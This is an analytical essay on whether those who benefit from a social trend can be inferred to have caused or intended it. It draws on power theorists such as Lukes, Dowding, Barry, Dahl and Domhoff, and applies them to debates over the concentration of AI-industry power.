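# Can the beneficiaries of a trend be inferred to have driven it? Intent and theories of power concentration

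## The inference from who benefits to who caused it

When a lasting social change benefits some people more than others, observers often conclude that those who benefited arranged it. If rents rise and landlords earn more, for example, observers might conclude that landlords caused the rise. Detectives, sociologists and conspiracy theorists all ask the underlying question, *cui bono?*, or "who benefits?" The benefit inference is the step from "this group gains from the trend" to "this group deliberately brought the trend about." It matters in arguments about artificial intelligence because the few companies that build the most capable systems have become very valuable, and people disagree about whether anyone planned it that way.

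In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, Laye (2025), an economist and AI entrepreneur, makes the typical claim that the firms already leading in AI are active rather than passive beneficiaries of regulation and often write it. He credits the observation to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. On this account, public worry about AI pushes lawmakers to make rules, but they lack expertise and turn for help to the firms they mean to regulate. The resulting rules shield those firms from competition. As a precedent, Laye cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which he argues entrenched the big banks because they could afford compliance departments and smaller banks could not.

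The word "authors" implies intent, because an author means to produce the text. Yet Laye calls the rules well-meaning and reports that the largest firms are the ones lobbying for lighter rules. A reader could draw any of three conclusions from the article, all with the same winners: that big firms wrote heavy rules on purpose, that lawmakers wrote them in good faith on the firms' advice, or that the firms wanted fewer rules but benefited from the ones they got.

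Political theorists have worried for decades about inferring who caused something from who benefits. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who wanted to separate people who do well by exercising power from "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". Barry's distinction is open to dispute, since Abizadeh defends the view that some agents have power through their place in a social structure. But anyone who says that a group caused its good fortune has to hold that the group exercised power and didn't just benefit from what others did.

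### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the benefit inference runs like this:

1. A trend occurred.
2. A group gained from the trend.
3. The group had the means to promote the trend.
4. So the group caused the trend.
5. So the group meant to bring the trend about.

An investigator can check each of the premises (steps 1 to 3) separately, but neither conclusion (steps 4 and 5) follows from the steps before it.

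Four terms help to show why. A *trend* is a change that continues in one direction over time, such as a yearly rise in the share of a town's commuters who cycle to work. A *beneficiary* is anyone whom the trend leaves better off, such as the owner of the town's bicycle repair shop. A *driver* is an actor without whose conduct the trend would not have occurred, or would have been markedly weaker. The town council is a driver if it built cycle lanes and few people would have taken up cycling without them. An *incidental benefit* is a gain that the beneficiary did not aim at. The shop owner's extra income is incidental if she just kept repairing bicycles as before, even if she foresaw the boom and was delighted by it.

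A trend can have several drivers, and a driver need not gain anything. The definition also has a consequence that some people will find wrong. If the county would have built the same lanes had the council refused, then the council isn't a driver, even though it built all of them, because the trend would have happened anyway. The definition is still useful because anyone who uses it to blame a particular actor has to consider what that actor's rivals or successors would have done in its place.

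### Where the argument breaks

A group can benefit from an event without having caused it. UEN Pressbooks' *Monocasual Explanation, and Cui Bono Inferences*, a textbook chapter on reasoning, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as its example. American military spending rose after the attacks and military contractors profited considerably, but their profit is no reason to think that they were behind the attacks. The inference fails partly because it confuses the attacks with the rise in spending that followed. Contractors plainly have some means of promoting higher military spending, but that is no evidence that they had a hand in the attacks. Whoever asserts step 3 needs to say what the group had the means to do.

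Step 3 is also easier to assert than to establish. The sociologist Steven Lukes describes a related error in a chapter added in 2005 to *Power* (Lukes 1974), the standard work on the subject. He calls it the "vehicle fallacy", which means equating power with the resources used to exercise it, such as money or weapons. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, but could not get the outcomes it wanted. Showing that a group has many assets therefore does not show that it could have produced the trend, let alone that it did.

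The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues in its report *Artificial Power* (2025) that it is "no coincidence" that AI research favours ever larger models. The institute points out that this preference fits the incentives of the companies that own most of the data and computing power. "No coincidence" could mean that the companies steered research towards scale. It could also mean that researchers found a method that worked and the companies happened to own what it needed. AI Now's own history contains elements of both. It recounts that around 2012 it became apparent that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and computation. The technology giants responded to this trend by moving quickly to hire talent and shore up advantages they already had. In AI Now's account, they then helped to drive the trend, because their laboratories'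 strong presence at the main research conferences shaped what the field worked on.

The same mistake can be made by starting from who loses. Lukes calls this the "paranoid fallacy", the assumption that people can lack power only because the powerful have schemed against them. The political theorist Keith Dowding has a similar term, the "blame fallacy", which Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss at length and with little sympathy in *Power and Luck*. Lukes accepts the warning but limits its scope, replying that deliberate acts do keep many people powerless. His examples are landlords who discriminate and officials who take bribes.

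Even if step 4 holds and the group did drive the trend, step 5 needs its own argument, because people cause many things they do not intend. Lukes's example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing in large cities. Renters, home-buyers, mortgage lenders, estate agents, developers, land-use regulators and transport planners all pursue their own interests, and their separate decisions can produce the shortage without any of them aiming at it. Existing homeowners gain when prices rise, and they help to push prices up whenever they outbid a neighbour or object to a new block of flats, but most of them probably do so because they want a bigger kitchen or a quiet street, not because they want higher prices.

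Lukes still counts politicians who could remedy the shortage and fail to do so as powerful and responsible, whether or not they wanted people to go without homes. He requires only that they could have foreseen the consequences and could have acted differently. A critic who agrees with him can therefore drop step 5 and still hold a group to account. That position is respectable, but it is a weaker charge than planning the outcome, and a critic who argues for it should not write as if the group had planned the outcome.

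The remaining gap lies in the phrase "the group", which appears in every step after the first and makes many people sound like a single person. Landlords, investors or AI companies may share an interest, but that alone doesn't make them an agent with a plan. For that they need a way to agree on what to do and a way to stop each member from leaving the work to the others. Social scientists call the difficulty of getting members to do their share the collective action problem. According to Lukes and Haglund, Dowding puts this problem at the centre of any account of who has power, since a group can fail to secure what its members want even when nobody is trying to stop it. Lukes attributes power to collectives as well as individuals, but only where the members have no such problems or can overcome them.

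Some groups can turn a shared interest into a shared plan more easily than others. LibreTexts' *The Lobbying Problem in a Democracy* gives the standard economic reasoning: when a policy brings large gains to a few and spreads its costs thinly over many, the few have more reason to lobby and are more able to do it. Six large companies, for example, can coordinate more easily than six million renters. But they won't necessarily do so, because they may also be fierce competitors. "Big Tech did it" might mean that one firm did it, that several firms did similar things independently, or that they acted together, and each claim needs different evidence.

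### Why people make the inference, and when it has force

The inference is attractive partly for psychological reasons. UEN Pressbooks points out that people most easily follow a story with a single line of causes. An economy has thousands of interacting causes, too many for anyone to master. The idea of a secret group that runs everything for its own profit is far easier to grasp, and it provides someone to blame. To a person who already believes that one group is behind events, asking who gained seems enough to identify it.

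A better reason for the inference is that people often act to benefit themselves. A gain that someone could foresee therefore supplies a motive, and a motive is some evidence of action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* lists "who benefits?" among the criteria for believing a conspiracy theory, under the heading of motives. A company that stands to make billions from a rule has more reason to lobby for it than one that stands to make nothing, so an investigator with limited time should start with the first company.

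A motive proves more when we already know that somebody caused the outcome on purpose, so the question *cui bono?* works much better in a murder inquiry than with a social trend. When the police find a body with a knife in it, they know that somebody killed the victim and meant to. Steps 4 and 5 are therefore already established, and the heirs' gain only helps the police decide which person to look at. With a social trend, the dispute is usually about whether anyone planned it at all.

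Most large trends have many beneficiaries, so knowing that someone benefited is a reason to consider them a possible driver, but it does little to show which beneficiary was responsible. Suppose a trend has twenty beneficiaries and exactly one of them drove it. If they are otherwise alike, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being the driver. The chance is lower if the trend may have had no driver among them.

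The inference from benefit to cause is stronger when a group benefits repeatedly. Lukes and Haglund contrast a single stroke of fortune, such as winning a lottery, with outcomes that match a group's interests again and again, and they argue that chance alone cannot plausibly explain the second. That seems right, but either someone's design or the way a society's institutions work could explain the pattern. Dowding would say that some groups are systematically lucky.

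The sociologist G. William Domhoff defends looking at who gains more strongly than most. In *Basics of Studying Power*, he reasons that if everyone in a society wants wealth, income and a long life, we can infer that the people who have the most of these things are the powerful ones. He supports this with comparisons between countries. In one study of Western democracies, incomes were more equal where voters had elected more social democrats to the legislature since 1945. Another study, covering 18 countries, found more equal incomes and higher welfare spending where trade unions and social democratic parties were strong. It would be odd for the distribution of these benefits to follow the strength of organised groups if it were an accident.

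Still, Domhoff asks who holds power, and the answer doesn't identify what drove any particular trend. He also adopts Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce *intended* effects, and notes approvingly that the sociologist Dennis Wrong later added the word "foreseen" to rule out accidental success. That definition is in tension with inferring power from who benefits, because a table of who owns what doesn't show whether an effect was intended or accidental. Domhoff concedes this when he allows that unintended consequences may partly determine who benefits. He therefore treats gain as one imperfect indicator among four, alongside holding office, winning policy disputes and having a reputation for power, and trusts the result most when all four point to the same people.

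### How concentrated AI is

The trend at issue in the AI debate is AI-enabled power concentration, meaning a shift, made possible by AI, of economic, political or military power to a few actors. The plainest facts about it concern chips and computing capacity. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

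Few firms train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. AI Now listed six key players in 2025: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list leaves out Chinese developers, and the firms on it are not fully independent, since Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. AI Now concludes that the market has hardly opened up since 2023, when a group of challengers seemed ready to disrupt it. Two of those challengers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now on the list.

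The work is expensive. AI Now cited a $5 billion loss at OpenAI and a $5.6 billion cash burn at Anthropic, and noted that in March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion.

Most of these numbers describe a level at one moment, whereas step 1 of the benefit inference requires a change over time. They also cover only one industry. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no company yet earns as much as 1% of world GDP. The guide expects strong pressure towards concentration if AI replaces most human labour, but it also names developments that would counter that pressure. Training could become a smaller part of the cost of a capable system, which would let more companies compete at the frontier, and firms that have fallen behind could catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run,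 would also reduce concentration for as long as they stay close behind the closed ones.

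## When a theory of power cannot be wrong

Suppose that open-weight models keep pace, training becomes cheap, and in ten years hundreds of firms share a market that a handful lead today. Anyone who believed that the leading companies controlled the direction of AI should then be less confident of it. But some theories of power fit even this outcome. A believer can say that the companies chose to look less dominant, or that whoever does best in the new market must have been in charge all along.

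Critics call such theories tautologies. Strictly, a tautology is a statement that is true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", so it tells us nothing about the world. But in arguments about power, people use the word for three different faults, and a theory can have one without the others.

### Three faults under one name

The simplest way to make a theory of power unfalsifiable is to define power as getting what benefits you. The powerful then always benefit, and no research could show otherwise. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the political scientist David Baldwin reads Lukes as defining power in a similar way, so that it always serves its holder's interests. Baldwin objects that this makes it hard to analyse Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, or parents who bankrupt themselves to send their children to college. Hitler had the power to launch the invasion even though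 it ruined him.

Baldwin prefers the advice of Robert Dahl, the political scientist whose work started much of the modern debate. Dahl recommended defining power and interests separately, because we can then still make any claim we like about how the two are related, and that claim could turn out to be false. To check whether a theory keeps them separate, we can ask the theorist to describe a powerful group that lost by using its power. If the theorist thinks the description contradicts itself, the theory has ruled out such a group by definition, when evidence should decide whether one exists.

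A theorist can define power carefully and still protect the theory by reinterpreting results. *Time for a change*, an article that argues for elite theory over a populist model of politics, states the theory in a way that makes this easy. If the masses benefit from a policy, it explains, either powerbrokers took a calculated step to manipulate them or the benefit was an accident. Both a rise and a cut in the minimum wage would fit that account. Rulers do sometimes buy off discontent, so the cynical reading may be right in a particular case. But someone who applies it to every concession has no reason to examine the individual cases. To test the theory, one can ask which policy, passed against the group's wishes, would count as a defeat for it.

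The remaining fault is to choose the driver after seeing who gained. Imagine that a town closes its high street to cars, the cafés do well, and people say the café owners were behind the closure. If shoppers had gone to the supermarket on the ring road instead, the same people would have blamed the supermarket. Their accusation is therefore evidence only that the café owners gained. A theorist can avoid this fault by naming the driver before the results are in, or by identifying it from evidence other than the gain, such as a record of who proposed the closure.

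All of these tests require the theorist to name in advance an observation that would count against the theory. The observation only has to make a believer less confident, not refute the theory. How much less confident depends on how probable the observation was under the rival explanations.

### Popper's conspiracy theory of society

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he also attacked what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that we explain a social event by finding the people who wanted and planned it. He thought this view descended from belief in Homer's gods, whose plots settled the course of the Trojan War. Once people stopped believing in the gods, he argued, they gave the same role to powerful groups such as monopolists.

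Popper accepted that people conspire, but argued that they rarely get what they planned, because social life is full of consequences that nobody intends. In his example, a man who urgently wants to buy a house surely doesn't want prices to rise, but he pushes them up by entering the market.

The philosopher Charles Pigden replied in *Popper Revisited* (1995) that few people, if any, hold the view that Popper attacks. Someone can suspect three cement firms of fixing a price without believing that conspirators cause everything, or even that most plots succeed. Many coups and assassinations have also gone roughly to plan. Refuting the general doctrine therefore does not weaken the suspicion about the cement firms.

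Pigden seems right about that, but Popper's argument still counts against the benefit inference, because that inference goes from a gain to a plan without any particular evidence of planning. If unintended outcomes are common, many outcomes will benefit someone even though nobody planned them.

Popper's complaint differs from the charge of tautology, because he argued that the conspiracy theory of society is false, and a tautology can't be false. Both complaints can't be true of the same version of a theory, so a critic has to decide which version to attack.

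### The dispute over who runs American towns

American political scientists applied Popper's standard of falsifiability to studies of local politics. In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter had reported that a business elite ran Atlanta. He asked well-informed residents to name the powerful, then interviewed the people they named. C. Wright Mills made a similar claim about the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956).

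Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, replied that such a theory can take a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, the theorist can say that a hidden group stands behind them. If that group doesn't rule either, the theorist can propose another behind it, and so on indefinitely. To avoid reinterpreting every result in this way, Dahl proposed a test, which Lukes quotes. Researchers should find important decisions on which the supposed elite wanted something different from any other likely group, and see whether the elite regularly got its way.

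Dahl went on to study decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). According to Baldwin, Dahl looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged people influential if they successfully initiated proposals. He found that different people were influential in each area. Scholars who reached this kind of conclusion became known as pluralists. The town's social and economic elites were also largely separate. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, points out that Dahl counted 231 "social notables" and 238 "economic notables", and that only 24 people were both.

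Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, criticised the idea that a class has "real" interests which its members may not recognise. If workers in a town agree with their employers about taxes, a theorist who has already decided what the workers' interests are can say that the workers are deceived about them. Then no opinion the workers hold can count against the theory. Polsby concluded that claims about class interests become "impossible ever to disprove" (quoted in Lukes) if researchers ignore behaviour that doesn't match their expectations.

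The argument became harder in 1962, when Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz observed that a group can also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up. If a factory owner can ensure that nobody on the council mentions the smoke from his chimney, a study of the council's votes will not detect his influence. That is surely possible, but it is hard to distinguish such a town from one where nobody minds the smoke. Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, called the new school "neo-elitists" and referred his readers to Popper on falsifiability.

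Wolfinger made the most damaging case against Bachrach and Baratz, using their own examples. They called the suppression of an issue a "nondecision", and by 1970 they had defined the term so broadly that, on Wolfinger's reading, a decision-maker commits one every time he wins. In their study of Baltimore, both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces counted as nondecisions. So did the main business association's warm support for racial integration, because it sustained a division between middle-class and militant Black residents. It is hard to think of anything the association could have done about integration that wouldn't have counted. Bachrach and Baratz also warned that questioning the people involved would help little, since they might be unaware of what had happened or want to hide it. They may be right, but discounting what participants say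 removes one of the few ways to find out that the theory is wrong.

Evidence can count against a claim about elites. Wolfinger recalls a study of Seattle in which Delbert Miller used interviews about reputation to identify a power structure of big businessmen. The most important issue of the period was a proposed "right-to-work" law, which would have barred employers from requiring workers to join or pay a union. Most of the leading businessmen on Miller's list supported it but were afraid to do so publicly, and it failed. One defeat doesn't prove that the businessmen were weak, but it should lower estimates of their control over the city.

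Silence can also be good evidence. *In the Footsteps of Community Power* (Herson, 1961) opens with Sherlock Holmes and the dog that did nothing in the night, and uses the story to ask whether the new studies of power had found anything unusual. The story also applies to the neo-elitists. The dog's silence was evidence because Holmes had reason to expect it to bark at a stranger. Neo-elitists needed a similar reason to expect open conflict in a quiet town before they could treat its absence as a sign of domination.

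Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution tried to supply a test that a theory of power could fail. He compared Gary, Indiana, a town that depended on a single steel company, with neighbouring East Chicago, which acted against its smoke more than a decade earlier. If East Chicago had been just as slow, the idea that the company kept Gary from acting would have looked much weaker. Lukes, who admired the study, maintains that his own view of power also yields hypotheses that evidence could refute. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumes there is no trade-off between clean air and jobs when he explains why steelworkers put up with the smoke. If there was such a trade-off, the workers may have understood their interests and chosen their wages.

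Merelman reports in a footnote that researchers who studied decisions tended to find pluralism, while those who studied reputations tended to find elites, and that differences between the towns only partly explained this. That the choice of method predicts the result so well is a reason to trust both camps less.

The charge of unfalsifiability applies to some formulations, such as the endless series of hidden rulers and the broad definition of a nondecision, but not to elite theory as a whole, which was never one theory. For example, Manley (1983) remarks in *Neo-Pluralism* that Domhoff is fairly comfortable with class analysis, while Mills took pains to reject it.

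Hunter's claim about Atlanta also proved testable. The political scientist Clarence Stone later studied the city's battles over urban renewal, using the pluralists' own decisional method among others. According to Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science*, Stone's results basically vindicated Hunter. Domhoff is a partisan in this dispute, so his verdict isn't neutral, but Stone's study could have contradicted Hunter.

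### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

A similar argument broke out in 2025 over the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. Beer also said it is no use claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

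In April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". By its logic, he argued, a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, and New York runs its buses to emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide. Taken literally, the slogan is true by definition. If "purpose" just means "effect", then no institution has ever failed at its purpose or had a side effect.

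In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), whose title abbreviates the slogan, Alexander gives a better argument that makes claims about purpose testable. If someone offered the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it would eventually adopt it. If someone warned that the cure rate was about to reach 70% and offered a way to bring it back to 66%, the managers would fire them. We can predict these responses by assuming that the hospital wants to cure as many people as it can, but we would predict them badly by assuming that it wants to cure two-thirds, even though that is the share it cures.

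One commenter came close to inferring intent from benefit alone when he claimed that his government had purposely raised house prices to benefit people who own assets. Alexander answers that, in the United States at least, many groups keep prices high for reasons of their own. Residents want their suburb to stay quiet, environmentalists want to protect open land, and opponents of gentrification block buildings that might attract the rich.

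Alexander accepts that homeowners' wish to protect their property values plays some part, but he doubts that it is the main motive. Rules that allow taller buildings usually make land worth more, so owners who cared mainly about money should support them, but most owners don't. This inference may be hasty, since owners might not know that their land would gain value, or might fear that a tower next door would make their house harder to sell. But Alexander is right to ask how owners would behave if protecting property values were their main motive.

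The exchange also includes an example of critics choosing the purpose after the fact. One commenter suggested that American prisons hold too many people, especially people of colour, because some actors want it that way. Alexander had seen people on the right use the slogan to argue that the courts let criminals off lightly because the system wants people to suffer crime. Both complaints are about the same institutions, and each critic treats the effect they hate most as the aim.

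Many of Beer's defenders read the slogan more mildly, as saying that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that we should consider this, but objects that the slogan presents one possible explanation as the only one. He also counts nine different meanings that commenters gave the slogan. Some are nearly trivial, such as the idea that things stay the same if nobody changes them.

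A commenter called Rob defended it as a reply to managers. He wrote that consultants like Beer spend their lives hearing people defend failing systems by restating what the systems are for. In his view, someone who knows the results and carries on has tacitly accepted them. That seems fair to tell a manager, though accepting a result is different from aiming at it.

Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed the most useful test in the exchange, which is whether the system would happily switch if it could do the good without the bad. A cancer hospital, for example, would gladly switch to curing everyone. Alexander likes the test but sees a difficulty. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the board, staff and donors might all welcome the change while the chief executive opposed it. There would then be no single answer to what "the charity"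 wants, and the investigator would have to ask each of them separately.

Aashish Reddy (2025) gave the fullest defence of the slogan in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. He agrees that it fails for hospitals and armies, because reality or an enemy prevents them from doing better. But he thinks it works for organisations whose own rules and incentives produce the bad result, since they could change the result by changing their structure. For example, if a civil service says it wants rapid innovation but rewards caution, then caution is a better guide to its purpose.

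Reddy also separates goals, which individuals have in their minds, from purposes, which belong to systems. A bird's wings have the purpose of enabling flight, he argues, although nobody designed them. This distinction makes the slogan defensible, but the slogan then no longer supports an accusation. In Reddy's sense, "the purpose of the AI industry is to concentrate wealth" implies nothing about what any executive wanted. A speaker may establish the claim in that sense while the audience hears it in the ordinary one. The audience then accepts the fifth step of the benefit inference, that the group meant to bring the trend about, without any argument for it.

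### Domhoff's reply

People who study elites have a better answer than redefining words. Domhoff, following the social psychologist Paul Lazarsfeld, treats power as an underlying trait that nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer power from signs, much as psychologists infer that someone is friendly. A powerful group should show certain signs, though not all of them on every occasion. Domhoff uses four signs and explains how each can mislead.

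| Indicator | What researchers look at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Shares of wealth, income, health and other things people want | Unintended consequences may shape the shares, or the powerful may pass some benefits down |
| Who governs? | Whether a group holds more important posts than its numbers would suggest | Some office-holders have formal authority and no real power |
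| Who wins? | Who starts, changes or blocks policies when groups disagree | Parts of the process stay hidden, and participants exaggerate or forget |
| Who has a reputation for power? | Names that informed people give in repeated rounds of interviews | The choice of informants, the wording of questions or newspaper publicity may bias the names |

Any one of these indicators could mislead a researcher, but each relies on a different kind of information, so Domhoff expects their errors to partly cancel out. For all four to point to the same wrong group, chance, publicity and bad memory would each have to favour that group separately. He can therefore keep the first indicator despite his concession about unintended consequences.

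The pluralists weren't persuaded. According to Domhoff, they argued that a skewed distribution of wealth might be accidental or reflect events in other countries, and that business leaders in public office might be figureheads. He grants that these are plausible defects in the indicators, but thinks they can't account for how unequal American wealth is, or for the large numbers of corporate leaders who have served in cabinets over many decades. He is probably right that accident can't explain so much, though what Dowding calls systematic luck still might.

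Of the three faults, this approach avoids the definitional one. Domhoff treats benefit as a sign of power rather than its definition, so he can describe a powerful group that gains nothing. The risk returns if a researcher has data only on wealth. Domhoff allows researchers to use fewer indicators when time or money is short, and a study that used only the first would infer power from gains alone.

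He mostly avoids reinterpreting defeats. He acknowledges that corporations sometimes lose, but says they usually lose to other industries and only rarely to the coalition of liberals and trade unions. A long run of union victories over the united opposition of business would refute that claim. The interviews about reputation can also produce unwelcome results, since two studies found business leaders less prominent in foreign cities than in American ones.

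But each sign appears only with some probability, so a missing sign never refutes the theory by itself. And if the poor gain, a determined theorist can always say that the powerful chose to pass some benefits down. Researchers could address both problems by stating beforehand how many signs must be missing before they give up the theory, and what evidence they would need to conclude that the powerful chose to let the poor gain.

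Domhoff's approach does the least to prevent people from choosing the driver after the fact. Three of his indicators help, because researchers can use them to identify a group without looking at its gains, but they may be less independent of the benefit indicator than they seem. If informants name the richest people in town because they assume that the rich run everything, the reputation indicator partly measures who benefits.

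More importantly, the indicators show who has power in general. A group could score highly on all four and still have played no part in causing the trend. Connecting the group to the trend requires tracing particular decisions, as Domhoff himself did for urban renewal in New Haven. Papers from the mayor and his main aide, which became available decades after Dahl's study, showed him that Yale University had played a larger part in obtaining federal money than he had thought. Such documents can tie a named body to a specific act, which a table of the city's richest residents cannot do.

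### The claim that every system seeks power

A theory can lose its content without anyone intending it, as happened in a 2025 discussion of AI. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) sorted the ways AI might concentrate power, partly by whether somebody seeks the power or it accumulates without a plan. A commenter objected that every system seeks power. The commenter argued that any system that survives has to predict its surroundings, and so has to minimise "free energy", a term from theoretical neuroscience for, roughly, how badly a system's expectations fit what it senses. The commenter took seeking power to mean gaining more causal control over the future, and concluded that every surviving system does it.

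This claim rests on a theory about what survival requires, which might be wrong, so it isn't a tautology on its face. But it would have us say that an AI company is seeking power when it lobbies for a licensing law to keep out its rivals, and also when it gives its best model away, provided that it stays in business. A company that accepts strict limits on what it may build must be seeking control over a longer period, since the commenter allows that some power-seekers are slow. The same reasoning applies to the regulator, and to any other group or living thing that survives. The claim is compatible with a deliberate takeover, an accidental monopoly and a market of a thousand equal firms, so observing any of these gives us no reason to believe or doubt it.

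Hadshar's reply restored the distinction that the comment had erased. She asks whether we should imagine an actor consciously trying to concentrate power, or power becoming concentrated without anyone planning it. An example of the first is a cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan for dictatorship. For the second, she imagines that extraordinarily persuasive AI systems arrive before any defence against them, and that competing developers fail to agree not to release them. Evidence could favour either description, because only the cabal would have to hold meetings. The commenter agreed and suggested "planned" and "unplanned" as better words.

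A cynical claim can pass the same test. Elsewhere in the comments on Hadshar's notes, one person describes the promise to share AI's wealth in the future as a distraction while a few people take all the power. Another thinks the promise is fairly sincere but will collapse once the rich no longer need anyone else's labour. Both expect the promise to fail, but evidence could settle their disagreement about whether it is sincere. People who make the promise as a distraction should resist any binding commitment to keep it, even one that costs them little today, while at least some of those who mean it should be willing to sign.

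## Power, luck and structural advantage

A falsifiable theory of power needs a way to describe people who do well without having much power. Brian Barry offered one in his 1980 article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" He used "luck" in an unusual sense, and later writers disagree about whether the term can apply to a whole class of people who keep doing well.

### Barry's sum

Barry defines *success* as the probability that someone gets the outcome they want. It is the sum of *luck*, the probability of getting that outcome without trying, and *decisiveness*, the increase in that probability that comes from trying.

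Suppose a committee of five passes any proposal that gets at least three votes. Member A has a proposal, and the other four each vote for it independently with the same probability. If A doesn't vote, the proposal needs at least three of the other four votes, and the chance of getting them is A's luck. If A votes for it, two of the others are enough. A's vote therefore matters only when exactly two of the others vote yes, and the chance of that is A's decisiveness.

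When each colleague votes yes with probability 0.8, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The chance that exactly three do is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, which is also 0.41, so A's luck is 0.82. The chance that exactly two do is 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or 0.15. Adding this to A's luck gives A a success of 0.97. The same calculation for colleagues who are less likely to vote yes gives the other rows.

| Chance that each colleague votes yes | A's luck | A's decisiveness | A's success |
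|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

A has one vote throughout, and it adds 0.15 in both the first row and the last. The whole difference between those rows comes from how many colleagues agree with A. Someone who saw only the results would wrongly think that A ran the committee in the first row and had no influence in the last.

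Decisiveness isn't power either, because it also depends on what other people want. A's decisiveness rises to 0.38 when each colleague is equally likely to vote either way, even though A has gained no votes. Barry defines power as the range of opposition that an actor can overcome. The other four can vote in 16 ways, and A's vote decides the result in six of them, however likely those six are. If A's vote counted double, A could win with one ally and would decide the result in ten of the 16. Even with the hostile colleagues in the last row, A would then succeed 59% of the time.

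*Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, shows that Barry's sum holds for any voting rule and any set of probabilities. It also explains why specialists have often confused success with decisiveness. If every pattern of votes is equally likely, success always equals (1 + decisiveness)/2, so the two seem to be the same quantity on different scales. The paper proves that this formula works for all voting rules only in that special case. The formula gives the right answer for the middle row, but it would put A's success at 0.58 in both of the other rows.

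The paper also considers a committee of five that can make a change only by unanimous vote. If all voting patterns are equally likely, a member who wants the change gets it one time in 16, while a member who wants to stop it always succeeds. Their votes are identical, and each is decisive only when all four colleagues vote yes. The second member succeeds more often because the rule favors the status quo.

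### Luck that comes with a position

In *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), Keith Dowding built on Barry's distinction. Rational choice theory models people as strategists who pursue their own preferences, and Dowding used it to define *social power* as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. Some groups regularly do well without using that ability. Dowding called them *systematically lucky* because their place in the social structure gets them what they want without any action on their part.

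His main example is capitalists. Elected governments must think about the next election, and moving to a socialist economy would make voters much worse off before it brought them any benefit. Governments therefore leave capitalism alone, and capitalists seldom need to defend it. Another example is property developers in towns where most residents also want growth. The developers get what they want, but so does nearly everyone else who cares about the matter, so their success doesn't prove that they control the town.

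Unlike the lucky, some people regularly lose, and Dowding warns against the *blame fallacy*, the assumption that powerful people must be stopping them. To reduce the smoke in Gary, the steel town in Crenson's study, Dowding proposes pollution controls throughout the United States, or the world if foreign competition requires it, so that no town loses jobs by acting first. Getting those controls adopted is a large collective action problem, and it would exist even if the steel company had done nothing to keep people in Gary from complaining.

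Lukes and Haglund remark that "responsibility fallacy" would be a better name, since people can make the same mistake when they give credit. For example, a government that takes office just before a worldwide boom will claim to have caused it.

Dowding also gives a test for telling power from systematic luck. A powerful group can respond when somebody challenges its interests, but a group that is merely lucky can't. Suppose that a tax exemption for warehouses benefits both a national retailer and a family firm. While the exemption is secure, nobody can tell from their tax bills which of them has power. When the government proposes to end it, the retailer hires lobbyists and keeps the exemption for large sites, while the family firm writes to its member of parliament and loses.

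The test is a good one, but it works only when someone challenges the group, and the most powerful groups may face few challenges. Dowding himself allows that politicians may avoid crossing business for fear that businessmen would intervene. The test also shows only what a group can do now, so even if the retailer later defended the exemption well, it may have had nothing to do with creating it.

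### Lukes and Haglund's objections

Lukes and Haglund argue that "systematic luck" stretches the word "luck" too far. In ordinary English, luck means either chance or fortune. They have already ruled out chance as an explanation of repeated gains, and attributing the gains to fortune or destiny doesn't explain them. Dowding had already conceded part of this when he wrote that systematic luck isn't mere happenstance. His label rules out one explanation, that the winners got their way by acting, but doesn't supply another.

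They also accuse Dowding of a double standard. They agree with him that nobody should credit elites with power just because they benefit, but say he readily calls elites lucky on similar evidence. A gain with no visible effort behind it could come from luck, or from effort that nobody saw or that took place long ago. Inferring luck from the gain alone therefore skips the same investigation as inferring a plot.

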